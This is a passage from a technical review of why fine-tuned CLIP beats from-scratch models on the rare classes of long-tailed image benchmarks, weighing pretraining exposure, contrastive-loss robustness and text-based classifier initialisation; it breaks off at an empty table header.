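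Rangwani, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *DeiT-LT*, leave CLIP out of their comparisons because it "has already seen tail concepts in abundance". They argue that its scores therefore do not indicate meaningful progress on long-tailed learning. Rangwani (2024) repeats the objection in the thesis *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data*. The DeiT-LT method trains a vision transformer on long-tailed data from scratch, partly by having it imitate a smaller convolutional network. It reaches 40.0% on the few-shot classes of ImageNet-LT, more than 30 points below fine-tuned CLIP.

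This is a sound rule for comparing training methods, but it applies to any outside pretraining. Rangwani and colleagues also exclude RAC, for example, because of its ImageNet-21K weights. The argument explains CLIP's advantage only if CLIP's data contained many examples of the rare classes and those examples caused the high scores.

### Is CLIP's data balanced?

Both the *DeiT-LT* paper and the thesis describe CLIP's training data as balanced. This has some basis, since OpenAI capped the number of image-text pairs per search query at 20,000. *The Benefits of Balance* (2024) describes such curation as resampling the data to bring the distribution of keywords closer to uniform, and treats it as a single step of an iterative balancing procedure.

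Capping the number of images per query still leaves the data far from uniform. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked at the query statistics of MetaCLIP, which replicates OpenAI's data collection with the same cap of 20,000. The average query has about 1,200 images, but over half of the 500,000 queries have fewer than 50, so the rarer half accounts for at most 2% of all matches. Even equal numbers per query would not give equal numbers per concept, because queries overlap ("sneaker" and "running shoes") and a picture found under "keyboard" often also shows a mouse and a computer.

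Other web datasets are similarly skewed. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* that over two-thirds of the concepts they looked for were almost absent relative to the size of the datasets. Concept frequencies in four public collections correlate at 0.63 to 0.97, although their creators gathered and filtered them in very different ways. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* the same extreme imbalance across the ImageNet classes, though MetaCLIP was somewhat more balanced than the rest. OpenAI has not released its own data, so nobody outside the company can count the classes in it directly, but it is probably skewed too because it came from the same web.

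CLIP's training data was not balanced, but a class that was rare among its 400 million pairs could still have far more images there than in ImageNet-LT, where a few-shot class has about 12. To train a classifier, Parashar and colleagues retrieved 500 images per ImageNet class from LAION-400M, a public dataset about the size of CLIP's. They collected roughly half a million images for the 1,000 classes, which suggests that nearly every class had hundreds of matching captions. In the larger LAION-2B, their initial search found 400 million captions for the same classes, or 400,000 per class on average before they filtered out irrelevant ones.

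If CLIP's data resembles LAION, "in abundance" is therefore a fair description for most ImageNet classes, though not for every dataset. Parashar and colleagues could retrieve at most one image each from LAION for two classes of satellite photograph, annual crops and herbaceous vegetation.

### What CLIP knows before fine-tuning

Zero-shot accuracy is a more direct test of what a model learned in pretraining. In *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured it for the ViT-B/16 versions of CLIP, MetaCLIP and OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP trained on LAION).

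| Benchmark | Model | Many | Medium | Few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | CLIP | 67.9 | 66.3 | 66.0 |
| ImageNet-LT | OpenCLIP | 67.2 | 65.0 | 64.3 |
| ImageNet-LT | MetaCLIP | 71.0 | 68.7 | 68.6 |
| Places-LT | CLIP | 36.6 | 38.0 | 45.5 |
| Places-LT | OpenCLIP | 41.4 | 38.1 | 40.3 |
| Places-LT | MetaCLIP | 38.8 | 37.9 | 40.4 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | CLIP | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | OpenCLIP | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
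| iNaturalist 2018 | MetaCLIP | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.0 |

On ImageNet-LT, CLIP is nearly as accurate on the few-shot classes as on the many-shot ones, as one would expect when the tail is artificial. Without using any ImageNet-LT training images, it also scores 26 points higher on the few-shot classes than the *DeiT-LT* transformer, which was trained on the full training set. This gap is probably the strongest evidence that CLIP had already learned these classes.

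On Places-LT, CLIP scores 8.9 points higher on the few-shot classes than on the many-shot ones, while OpenCLIP scores 1.1 points lower and MetaCLIP only 1.7 higher. The three models share an architecture, so Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the pretraining data. They also found that the accuracies of CLIP and OpenCLIP on individual Places classes differ by 10.4 points on average. Which scenes a model recognises evidently depends heavily on the web data it was trained on. CLIP's advantage on the rare Places classes looks partly like luck, because the classes left with few images happen to be ones it handles well.

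On iNaturalist, CLIP classifies about 4% of the images correctly. Random guessing among the 8,142 species would get 0.012%, so CLIP has learned something about them, and Shi and colleagues found it accurate at broad categories such as kingdom and phylum. But this is weak evidence that CLIP had seen many images of the rare species, though Rangwani and colleagues name iNaturalist, along with ImageNet-LT, as a dataset whose concepts overlap with CLIP's training data.

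These results also show little sign that species rare in iNaturalist are rare in CLIP's pretraining data too. The larger ViT-L/14 model did better on many-shot species than on few-shot ones, but ViT-B/16 did slightly better on the few-shot ones.

### What fine-tuning adds

If CLIP learned the rare classes during pretraining, fine-tuning should add little to its accuracy on them. As a rough check, the table below subtracts zero-shot accuracy from fine-tuned accuracy. For ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, both scores come from Shi and colleagues' 2024 paper and use test-time ensembling. For iNaturalist, the zero-shot scores come from Chen and colleagues, and the fine-tuned scores are Shi and colleagues' results without ensembling.

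| Benchmark | Group | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | Many | 69.2 | 81.3 | 12.1 |
| ImageNet-LT | Medium | 67.6 | 77.4 | 9.8 |
| ImageNet-LT | Few | 67.7 | 73.4 | 5.7 |
| Places-LT | Many | 38.3 | 51.7 | 13.4 |
| Places-LT | Medium | 39.2 | 53.1 | 13.9 |
| Places-LT | Few | 45.9 | 50.9 | 5.0 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | Many | 3.6 | 72.4 | 68.8 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | Medium | 4.4 | 79.0 | 74.6 |
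| iNaturalist 2018 | Few | 4.1 | 81.1 | 77.0 |

On ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, training improves accuracy on the few-shot classes less than half as much as on the many-shot ones. Zero-shot CLIP already reaches at least 90% of the final accuracy on the few-shot classes in both datasets. The contrast is sharper when Shi and colleagues freeze the backbone and train only the classifier, which adds 8.4 points for the many-shot classes on ImageNet-LT and 0.3 for the few-shot ones. Training on a dozen images of a class therefore barely improves CLIP's accuracy on it unless the backbone is trained too.

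The subtraction gives only a net change, so a gain of five points could come from ten points of new correct answers and five of new mistakes. Recognizing a class before training also doesn't guarantee a good score afterwards, because a poorly chosen training procedure can fail to use what CLIP learned in pretraining. When Shi and colleagues put a new classifier on CLIP's image features and trained it with plain cross-entropy, without starting from the text features, few-shot accuracy on ImageNet-LT was 13.8%. The same pretrained model gets about 67% zero-shot.

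iNaturalist is the bigger difficulty for the argument. About 95% of the few-shot accuracy there appears only with fine-tuning, so CLIP's ability to name the class beforehand can't be the whole story.

CLIP may still have been trained on photographs of these species without their names. A photograph captioned "a bird in my garden" may help the image encoder learn what a species looks like without connecting it to the name on iNaturalist's list. Zero-shot accuracy would then understate how much information the image features contain about the species.

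CLIP's accuracy depends a good deal on the class names used. Parashar and colleagues replaced each class name with its most common synonym in the pretraining captions, such as "ATM" for "cash machine". Without any change to the model, average accuracy over eight datasets rose from 62.6% to 66.0%, and accuracy on flowers from 68.0% to 76.6%. So CLIP can recognize some classes that seem unfamiliar to it when they are given a more common name.

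Better coverage of species in the captions also helps. *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) describes a model trained on 33 million images collected by searching for specific entities, including species. It gets 38.3% zero-shot on the 1,010 species of iNaturalist 2019, against 10.9% for OpenAI's model of the same design, which was trained on twelve times as many images. CLIP's low score on species is evidently not due to the training method. But neither result shows how much CLIP's image encoder had learned about species it couldn't identify zero-shot, and the defender's reply depends on that.

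Fine-tuned CLIP has a larger lead over models trained from scratch on the dataset where it was more accurate before fine-tuning, which gives some indirect support to the case that it had already seen the rare classes. On the few-shot classes of ImageNet-LT, where CLIP starts at 66% accuracy, *LIFT+*, which fine-tunes CLIP, beats *DeiT-LT*, which trains from scratch, by 31.7 points. On iNaturalist, where CLIP starts at 4%, the lead is only 4.6 points (80.8% against 76.2%).

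But these are only two datasets, and they differ in other ways. iNaturalist has almost four times as many training images, all of living things, so a model trained from scratch can learn about a rare beetle from the common ones. A model trained from scratch on ImageNet-LT has much less to learn from.

### Counting concepts in the pretraining data

Two research groups have tried to measure directly whether accuracy depends on concept frequency. This is hard because web captions have no class labels and people use different names for the same thing.

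Parashar and colleagues count the captions that mention each class. They use a language model to generate synonyms of each class name, then search the captions for every synonym. A search for "tiger" also returns captions about tiger sharks and Tiger Woods, so they use a second language model to check whether the word in each caption refers to the class as defined. To test this filter, they collect 32 image-text pairs per class and adjust the definitions until more than 85% of the captions it keeps are relevant.

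They then defined the tail of each dataset as the 20% of its classes that were least frequent in the pretraining data, rather than the few-shot classes of a long-tailed training set, and measured OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy. With a ViT-B/32 model trained on LAION-400M, accuracy on ImageNet was 55.2% for the tail classes and 64.8% for the others. Averaged over nine datasets, it was 52.5% and 65.7%. Training on LAION-2B, which is several times larger, narrowed the average gap from 13.2 points to 10.2.

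In the supplement to *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, rare classes trail the others by 29 points for birds, 19 for flowers, and only 4 for pets. On textures, rare classes do about a point better than the others, which Parashar and colleagues attribute to ambiguous labels (any polka-dotted fabric is also dotted). They don't discuss food, where rare classes do 2 points better.

Udandarao and colleagues checked images as well as captions when counting concepts. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, looked each one up in an index of caption words, and used an image-tagging model to mark which concepts appeared in each picture. A pair counted toward a concept only if the concept was in both the caption and the picture. Checking both matters because they often disagree. In 5% of LAION-400M pairs and 36% of pairs from a Flickr dataset, no concept was found in both the picture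 and the caption.

Across 10 CLIP models and 17 classification datasets, average zero-shot accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of concept frequency $f$:

$$\text{accuracy}(f) \approx a + b\,\log_{10} f .$$

Each tenfold increase in frequency adds the same $b$ points, so going from 100 pairs to 1,000 helps as much as going from 100,000 to a million. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* uses the word "exponential" because steady gains in accuracy require exponentially more pairs. A few thousand pairs can therefore help a lot with a class that would otherwise have almost none, and the argument about CLIP's rare classes depends only on this.

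Udandarao and colleagues also built Let It Wag!, a test set of 130,000 images of the 290 concepts that were least frequent across the pretraining datasets, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. They tested 40 CLIP models and found accuracy up to 20 points lower on this set than on ImageNet, with smaller drops for larger models.

Parashar and colleagues miss anything that a picture shows but its caption doesn't mention, and they can't measure how many relevant captions their search overlooks. Udandarao and colleagues' method depends on the accuracy of the tagging model. More importantly for long-tailed training, both studies relate pretraining frequency to zero-shot accuracy, and neither shows that a class that was frequent in pretraining has higher accuracy after fine-tuning on five images. That seems likely on ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, where CLIP has most of its final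 few-shot accuracy before fine-tuning, but this is an inference.

### Rare, or just hard?

The correlation between frequency and accuracy could also arise because rare things are harder to tell apart. Wen and colleagues point out that the ImageNet classes rarest in web data are mostly fine-grained biological categories. Parashar and colleagues found that the night snake, for example, is one of the rarest ImageNet classes in LAION, and CLIP gets under 10% of its images right. But a night snake also looks a lot like the many other snakes in ImageNet, so more pictures might not help much.

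Testing whether a class's frequency matters apart from its difficulty requires changing only the frequency. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) comes close by training CLIP-style models on LAION-400M and showing them rare concepts more often than a random sample would. On the ImageNet classes rarest in the captions, the resulting model beat a standard one that had seen twice as many samples, and it did almost as well on the common classes. A model trained on a random selection of the same reduced size did worse at every frequency. The classes were no easier to tell apart in any of these runs, so frequency must have some effect of its own.

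The Places-LT scores support the same conclusion. CLIP and OpenCLIP are tested on the same classes and images, so differences in difficulty can't explain why CLIP does better on the few-shot classes and OpenCLIP doesn't.

Frequency leaves a lot unexplained. Some common classes also have low accuracy, and CLIP's accuracy depends less on frequency than that of supervised models. Class difficulty probably accounts for part of the slope that Udandarao and colleagues measured, but nobody yet knows how much.

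### Removing test-like images from pretraining

A stronger version of the argument is that CLIP had also seen images nearly identical to the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this by removing such images from the training data and retraining CLIP.

They started with a deduplicated, 200-million-image version of LAION and added the ImageNet training images with simple captions. They measured the similarity of two images by the cosine between their CLIP feature vectors. For each test image, they found the closest ImageNet training image and deleted every web image that was closer. The remaining web images were no more similar to the test set than ImageNet is. They then trained a ViT-B/32 model on each version of the data.

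| Test set | Before removal | Images removed | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 68.7 | 0.4 million | 68.6 |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions) | 72.9 | 5.7 million | 69.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50.2 | 8.3 million | 44.8 |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs didn't change, and accuracy on sketches fell by about five points. We would expect an ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on photographs to reach only about 14% on sketches, so near-duplicates of the test images explain a small part of CLIP's advantage there. They matter even less for ImageNet-LT, which uses the ImageNet validation images as its test set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that 0.14% of those images, about 70 out of 50,000, have near-duplicates in LAION-400M.

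This rules out copying, at least for models trained on LAION. Prior exposure to the class may still matter, because every training set in the experiment contained the ImageNet training images, over a thousand per class. Adding those images to LAION raised accuracy on the validation set from 62.1% to 68.7%, although they made up only 0.6% of the data. A modest number of relevant, well-labelled images in pretraining can evidently make a large difference.

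Heavier pruning lowers accuracy much more. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the 50 to 150 million images most similar to a test set, accuracy dropped far faster than when they removed the same number at random. Removing the least similar images had little effect on accuracy until half the dataset was gone. When Udandarao and colleagues repeated the removal of 50 million similar images, accuracy fell substantially but was still higher on more frequent concepts.

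A follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), removed renditions such as drawings from the training data, instead of just near-copies of test images. The researchers trained a classifier to separate renditions from natural photographs and used it to build a set of 57 million natural images. CLIP models trained on this set did much worse on renditions. The earlier model could still handle the test sketches without close matches in its training data because that data contained plenty of other sketches.

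None of these studies ran the equivalent experiment for long-tailed learning, which would be to delete every image-text pair that shows one of the 136 few-shot classes of ImageNet-LT, retrain CLIP, and fine-tune it on the benchmark. If few-shot accuracy dropped to the level of training from scratch, that would settle the argument in favour of Rangwani and colleagues. If it stayed near 70%, CLIP's advantage would have to come from more general features, which it could have learned from other classes.

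### Why CLIP would beat ImageNet-21K

Prior exposure can explain why pretrained models beat models trained from scratch, but it explains why CLIP beats an ImageNet-21K backbone on Places-LT only if CLIP's data covered the rare scenes better. This is plausible, since ImageNet-21K has thousands of plant and animal classes and was not a collection of scenes. The scores also fit this explanation. Zero-shot CLIP gets 45.5% on the few-shot classes of Places-LT, close to the 46.3% that the ImageNet-21K backbone in *LIFT+* gets after fine-tuning. On the many-shot classes, zero-shot CLIP is 12 points behind the fine-tuned ImageNet-21K backbone, and CLIP's lead after fine-tuning is smaller than on the few-shot classes.

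Coverage would also explain the reversals on iNaturalist and CIFAR-100-LT, because ImageNet-21K includes many species and overlaps with the CIFAR classes. But this explanation is easy to fit to results that are already known, and nobody in these studies counted how many images of each Places or iNaturalist class the two pretraining sets contain.

Fine-tuning OpenCLIP is a better test, because it starts out five points less accurate than CLIP on the few-shot Places classes. If coverage of those classes produces CLIP's lead over ImageNet-21K, OpenCLIP should have a noticeably smaller lead after the same fine-tuning. If its lead were just as large, the cause would have to be something the two models share, such as training on captions or having a text encoder.

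## The case for caption-based contrastive training

The training method that CLIP and OpenCLIP share may make a model less sensitive to imbalance in its data. On this view, web data has a long tail, but it harms CLIP less than it would harm an ordinary classifier. Wen and colleagues, who had counted the ImageNet classes in several web datasets, make the most detailed case. They ran about 400 training experiments to find which parts of CLIP's training matter. The rare classes in these experiments are rare in the pretraining data, not in a downstream few-shot dataset.

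### Frequency and accuracy, class by class

Wen and colleagues measure sensitivity to imbalance with Spearman's rank correlation. They rank the $K$ classes once by number of training images and once by the model's accuracy, and compare the two rankings. If $d_k$ is the difference between the two ranks of class $k$ and there are no ties,

$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)} .$$

A rank correlation of 1 between a class's frequency and the model's accuracy on it means that the model is always more accurate on more frequent classes, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. A second correlation measures how closely a class's frequency is related to the number of times the model predicts it. The test set is balanced, so a high value here means the model predicts frequent classes too often.

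The study used three datasets. ImageNet-Captions consists of ImageNet training images with their original titles, descriptions and tags from the photo site Flickr. LAIONet is a subset of LAION-400M whose captions match ImageNet class definitions. YFCC-15M has 15 million captioned Flickr images, though a supervised classifier can use only the roughly 2.9 million whose captions name an ImageNet class.

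| Training data | Accuracy, supervised | Accuracy, CLIP | Predictions, supervised | Predictions, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Captions (0.45M images) | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| LAIONet (3.26M images) | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| YFCC-15M | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.14 |

CLIP's correlations with class frequency are lower on every dataset, but the difference is much larger for how often each class is predicted than for accuracy. On LAIONet, the most direct test on web images, the correlation between class frequency and accuracy only falls from 0.63 to 0.52. CLIP mostly avoids overpredicting frequent classes, but it is still more accurate on them than on rare ones.

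In the controlled experiments, both kinds of model were ResNet-50s trained from scratch with the same image augmentation, but CLIP used AdamW and the classifiers used stochastic gradient descent. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that Adam-family optimisers work better on heavy-tailed data, so the table alone can't show that the contrastive task is responsible for the difference.

### Why a batch of captions is more balanced than a list of classes

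An ordinary classifier scores each image against all its classes during training, so every batch without a rare class pushes that class's score down. CLIP's training compares each image only with the captions in the current batch, so if no caption mentions the rare class, nothing directly pushes its score down.

In one pass over the roughly 449,000 images of ImageNet-Captions, with all 999 classes as candidates for each image, a class with 10 images is the right answer 10 times and a wrong answer about 448,990 times. A class with 1,000 images is the right answer 1,000 times and a wrong answer about 448,000 times. In CLIP training, each caption is the right answer for one image and a wrong answer for the other $N-1$ images in its batch, whatever it describes. The table gives the number of times each class is a wrong answer for every time it is the right one.

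| Candidates for each image | Class with 10 images | Class with 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| All 999 classes | 44,899 | 448 |
| 100 classes, drawn in proportion to frequency | about 100 | about 100 |
| Captions in a batch of 1,024 | 1,023 | 1,021 |

The small class has 100 times as many negatives per positive as the large one with the full list, but about the same number with either of the other two. Drawing the 100 classes without regard to frequency would cut the number for both classes by a factor of ten and leave the 100-fold gap. These counts exaggerate the practical difference, because a wrong answer has little effect on training once the model assigns it a very low probability.

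*Disentangling Sampling and Labeling Bias for Learning in Large-Output Spaces* (2021) reached a similar conclusion mathematically, before Wen and colleagues' experiments. When the negatives come from the batch and all have the same weight, the loss puts less emphasis on rare labels as wrong answers, so negative updates don't overwhelm them. Weighting the same negatives differently can instead favour frequent labels, so sampling from the batch is not enough by itself.

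Bayes' rule shows what the contrastive task corrects. Suppose every caption names one class, and the model has to match an image $x$ to one of $N$ captions, where the other $N-1$ are random draws from the data. Let $\pi_y$ be the frequency of class $y$. If caption $i$ is the match, the probability of the list is $P(y_i \mid x)$ times the frequencies of all the other captions' classes. The odds between two candidates are then

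$$\frac{P(i \text{ is the match})}{P(j \text{ is the match})} = \frac{P(y_i \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{y_i}}{P(y_j \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{y_j}} .$$

So an ideal contrastive model scores a class by $\log P(y \mid x) - \log \pi_y$, up to a constant. This is the logit adjustment of Menon and colleagues, but contrastive training produces it without a separate step. The adjustment removes the preference for frequent classes but doesn't add images of rare ones. This fits the correlations above, where CLIP's predictions are nearly uncorrelated with class frequency on two of the three datasets, while its accuracy is still correlated with frequency.

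Wen and colleagues explain the effect slightly differently. A batch of 1,024 from ImageNet-Captions contains only about 600 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and they suggest that a small set of candidates shields a rare class from most of the dominant ones. This is plausible for a set of 100 candidates. But a class with 1,000 images would appear in about 90% of batches of 1,024, so a rare class in such a batch usually still competes with the dominant ones. The more reliable effect of CLIP's batches is that the rare class is less often a wrong answer for images of other classes.

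### Giving a classifier fewer candidates

To test the mechanism, Wen and colleagues trained supervised classifiers with a subset of the classes that changed at each step. They started with the classes present in the batch and added others, sampled according to their frequency, until the set reached a fixed size. They tried sets of 50, 100, 200 and 500 classes, as well as the full 1,000.

Smaller sets of classes made the classifier's predictions less dependent on class frequency, down to about the level of a CLIP model trained on simple template captions. Medium-sized sets also improved accuracy, and about 100 classes worked best. These results are the study's best evidence for the contrastive mechanism, because the classifiers had no captions and the optimiser stayed the same.

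Two smaller results support the frequency explanation over the shielding one. Choosing the extra classes uniformly worked slightly worse than choosing them by frequency, although uniform choice leaves out more of the dominant classes. Larger batches had no noticeable effect on CLIP, although they contain more classes, and the ideal scores derived above don't depend on batch size either. Neither result is decisive, because the first difference was small and Wen and colleagues mention the second only in passing.

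### What the captions and the data add

The contrastive task is only part of the explanation. Wen and colleagues also varied the text in ImageNet-Captions while keeping the images the same. The versions ranged from one where every caption was a template around the class name, such as "a photo of a payphone", to one that combined the photographer's title, description and tags. One payphone picture is titled "A Phone Call at Night" and has tags that include "telephone" and "black and white".

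More descriptive text gave higher overall accuracy and a weaker correlation between class frequency and accuracy. Models trained on only part of the text did about as well as those trained on templates. Detailed captions may help because they mention features that classes share, so the model can learn something about a rare class from pictures of other things. But combining titles, descriptions and tags also makes the caption more likely to name the object, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

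Wen and colleagues also tested the effect of image variety using LAIONet, which keeps an image only if its caption is similar enough to the class definition. Loosening this filter lets in more varied images of each class. When every version of the dataset was cut to 0.45 million images, models trained on the more loosely filtered versions were less sensitive to class frequency. However, the class imbalance of web data made models more biased, and giving LAIONet the class frequencies of ImageNet-Captions reduced this bias.

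Training on more data also raised accuracy and reduced sensitivity to class frequency in experiments with random subsets of LAIONet, from about 100,000 images up to the full 3.26 million. The same trend appears across 41 publicly available CLIP models trained on 12 million to 2.5 billion image-text pairs. Those models also differ in architecture and training schedule, so the LAIONet experiments better isolate the effect of dataset size.

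CLIP can also learn from pictures of things outside the test classes. Its correlations with class frequency fell when Wen and colleagues replaced the YFCC images that match an ImageNet class with the whole of YFCC-15M. A supervised classifier can't use the extra images because it has no labels for them. But when the same study added labelled classes to ImageNet-Captions, the supervised model also became less sensitive to imbalance. Captions help here mainly by making more data usable. An ImageNet-21K backbone, with its 21,000 classes, gets some of the same benefit.

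### One training image, or none

To test how far this robustness goes, Wen and colleagues cut between 5 and 500 classes of ImageNet-Captions to a single image each. In another version, they removed all of those classes' images. They then measured accuracy on the reduced classes and on the rest.

CLIP trained from scratch failed on the reduced classes, so contrastive training with captions was not enough at this scale to learn a class from one picture. Accuracy was restored by replacing the text encoder with the one from OpenAI's CLIP and freezing it, so that only the image encoder learned. The best averages on the reduced classes still appear to be only around 20%.

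Wen and colleagues also tried to give a supervised classifier CLIP's ability to recognize classes without training images. When the classifier learned its own class weights, the weights for all of these classes were nearly identical, so it couldn't tell them apart. Replacing the weights with CLIP's text features for the class names kept the classes distinct, but accuracy improved only slightly, and only for a few classes. The image features were still biased towards the classes that had images. When they also subsampled the classes during training, the classifier did about as well as CLIP with the frozen text encoder.

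The last result shows that class subsampling can improve both the image features and the classifier's final scores. But CLIP failed without the borrowed text encoder, which had already trained on 400 million image-text pairs that probably included all of these classes. The experiment therefore supports prior exposure as an explanation at least as much as it supports the contrastive task.

CLIP looks better on classes that are naturally rare in a larger dataset. Wen and colleagues found 29 ImageNet classes with fewer than ten matching captions in YFCC-15M. A CLIP model trained from scratch on that dataset reached at least 50% accuracy on 12 of them and averaged 48% over all 29. This could mean that CLIP learns well from a handful of examples once it has trained on enough other data. But Wen and colleagues accept that their search may have missed some captions, in which case these classes were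 less rare than they seemed. The model got 48% on the Kuvasz, a dog breed for which they found no matching captions.

### How much sensitivity remains

In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar and colleagues describe a strong correlation between concept frequency and accuracy, while Wen and colleagues call it weak. Different counting methods explain little of the disagreement, since the two sets of ImageNet class counts correlate at about 0.83. Grouping matters more, because Parashar and colleagues average over groups of classes, which smooths out the large differences between individual classes. When Wen and colleagues grouped their own results in the same way, the rare classes also did worse on average, although many individual ones did well. Both descriptions can be right, because Wen and colleagues' main claim is only that CLIP is less sensitive to concept frequency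 than supervised training is.

CLIP's sensitivity to class frequency also depends on the kind of class. Models trained on at least 400 million pairs show little sensitivity on most of the datasets Wen and colleagues checked, including Places365, the source of the Places-LT classes. The exceptions were datasets of birds, flowers and satellite images. When larger models fail, they usually confuse a class with a few similar ones. Some of these errors have little to do with frequency, such as confusing ImageNet's separate "sunglass" and "sunglasses" classes.

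*Uncover the Balanced Geometry in Long-Tailed Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary CLIP training is vulnerable to long-tailed data in principle, because imbalance can reduce the separation between classes. A contrastive loss gives each example equal weight, so a class with more examples can take up more of the feature space. The paper's alternative, GeoCLIP, groups the training data into clusters and arranges them so that the angle between any two clusters is the same. In small-scale pretraining, it raised average zero-shot accuracy from 10.33% to 14.09%.

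This is compatible with the counts above, because contrastive training evens out the ratio of wrong answers to right ones, but a class with 1,000 images still gives the model 100 times as many examples as a class with 10. GeoCLIP's gain shows that ordinary CLIP training can be improved, but not that supervised training would have done better.

Other researchers now control the mix of concepts directly. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* draws a new sample for each pass and shrinks the largest clusters without making all clusters the same size. *Concept Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language Image Pretraining* (2026) lets researchers choose the distribution of concepts to suit a downstream task. There would be much less reason to develop either method if the contrastive loss handled imbalance by itself.

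### From pretraining to fine-tuning

None of these experiments fine-tunes a model on ImageNet-LT, Places-LT or iNaturalist 2018. The robustness can explain CLIP's downstream advantage only if it remains in the image features after someone adds a new classifier and trains on different data. That it does remain is an inference. Some of the measured benefit probably doesn't carry over, because the largest effect was on how often the model predicts frequent classes, and *LIFT+* already used logit adjustment to correct both backbones for downstream class frequency in its matched comparison.

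Wen (2024), in *A study of CLIP on model robustness and data imbalance*, argues that a "CLIP-like loss is also needed in downstream" training, based on supervised models trained on the reduced ImageNet-Captions. This seems too strong as a general rule, since Shi and colleagues reached 71.7% on the few-shot classes of ImageNet-LT by fine-tuning CLIP with the logit-adjusted loss over the full list of classes.

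The best evidence about features comes from an experiment without captions. DINO learns from unlabelled images by sorting them among thousands of learned prototypes, which act much like classes. Wen and colleagues trained it on LAIONet, first with all 65,536 prototypes at every step and then with a random subset. To test the features, they froze the network and trained a linear classifier on each of 12 other datasets.

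| Pretraining data | Prototypes used at each step | Average score over 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | All 65,536 | 60.8 |
| LAIONet | All 65,536 | 56.7 |
| LAIONet | All of a smaller set of 16,384 | 57.1 |
| LAIONet | 16,384 of 65,536, chosen at random | 60.0 |

Subsampling the prototypes recovered most of the performance lost by training on imbalanced web data, while simply using fewer prototypes did not, so a changing set of candidates can produce features that transfer better. But subsampling only brought the web-trained model roughly level with the ImageNet one, and left it 5.9 points behind on birds. ImageNet-1K is nearly balanced, so imbalance did little to harm the backbone trained on it. Contrastive training may matter mostly because it lets a model learn from a huge, uneven collection with a smaller loss in performance. Any advantage over ImageNet would then have to come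 from what the collection contains.

The downstream results suggest that robustness to pretraining imbalance isn't the main cause of CLIP's advantage on rare classes. Most few-shot classes in ImageNet-LT probably had plenty of examples in CLIP's data, so robustness should matter little there. It should matter more on iNaturalist, if many of its species are rare on the web, but there the ImageNet-21K backbone is slightly ahead of CLIP. Wen and colleagues' results on birds and flowers suggest that this is because CLIP is more sensitive to pretraining frequency for fine-grained natural classes than for most others.

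## The case for the text encoder as a starting classifier

CLIP's text encoder can turn a class name into a vector in the same space as the image features, whereas an ImageNet backbone needs images of a new class before it can represent that class in a classifier. A classifier initialized with these text vectors gives a class with five training images as good a start as one with a thousand, provided the captions used to train CLIP covered both names well.

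This explanation is about the classifier on top of the image features, not the features themselves, so researchers can test it by keeping CLIP's image encoder and changing only the classifier's starting weights.

### From a class name to classifier weights

Text-based initialisation needs only one pass through the text encoder. Let $\psi(t_k)$ be the text feature of the prompt for class $k$, such as "a photo of a lighthouse", and let $P_T$ and $P_I$ be the matrices that project text and image features into CLIP's shared space. Apart from scaling, the zero-shot score is the dot product of the two projected features, which we can regroup:

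$$\big(\phi(x)P_I\big)\cdot\big(\psi(t_k)P_T\big) \;=\; \phi(x)\cdot\big(\psi(t_k)\,P_T P_I^{\top}\big).$$

The last bracket depends on the class but not on the image, so it can serve as the weight vector of an ordinary classifier:

$$w_k = \psi(t_k)\,P_T P_I^{\top}.$$

In *LIFT+*, Shi and colleagues compute these vectors once and discard the text encoder. Each class's score is 25 times the cosine similarity between $\phi(x)$ and $w_k$, and training adjusts $w_k$ along with the adapters. Before the first update, the classifier's predictions are close to zero-shot CLIP's. They may differ because the cosine divides by the length of $w_k$ instead of the length of the text vector in the shared space, and the ratio of these lengths can vary between classes.

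CLIP's text vectors are no use to an ImageNet-21K backbone, since nothing trained its features to match them. Its best substitute is class-mean initialisation, which starts each class from the average feature of its $n_k$ training images:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\phi(x_i).$$

This average is unreliable for a rare class. If the images are independent draws and their features scatter around the true centre of the class with total variance $V$, the expected squared error of the average is $V/n_k$. With five images, the average is typically about 45% as far from the centre as a single image is. With 1,280 images, it is less than 3% as far. If the five images shared a background or a camera angle, the error would be larger than $V/n_k$.

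A text vector has no sampling error of this kind, but it points in the wrong direction if captions use a word differently from the dataset, and more training images don't fix that.

### How much the starting point matters

Shi and colleagues compared four ways of starting the classifier, all with adapters on CLIP ViT-B/16. For the "linear probing" row, they first trained a classifier on the frozen image features and then started from its weights. All scores in this table use test-time ensembling.

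| Starting classifier | ImageNet-LT: Many | Medium | Few | Places-LT: Many | Medium | Few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
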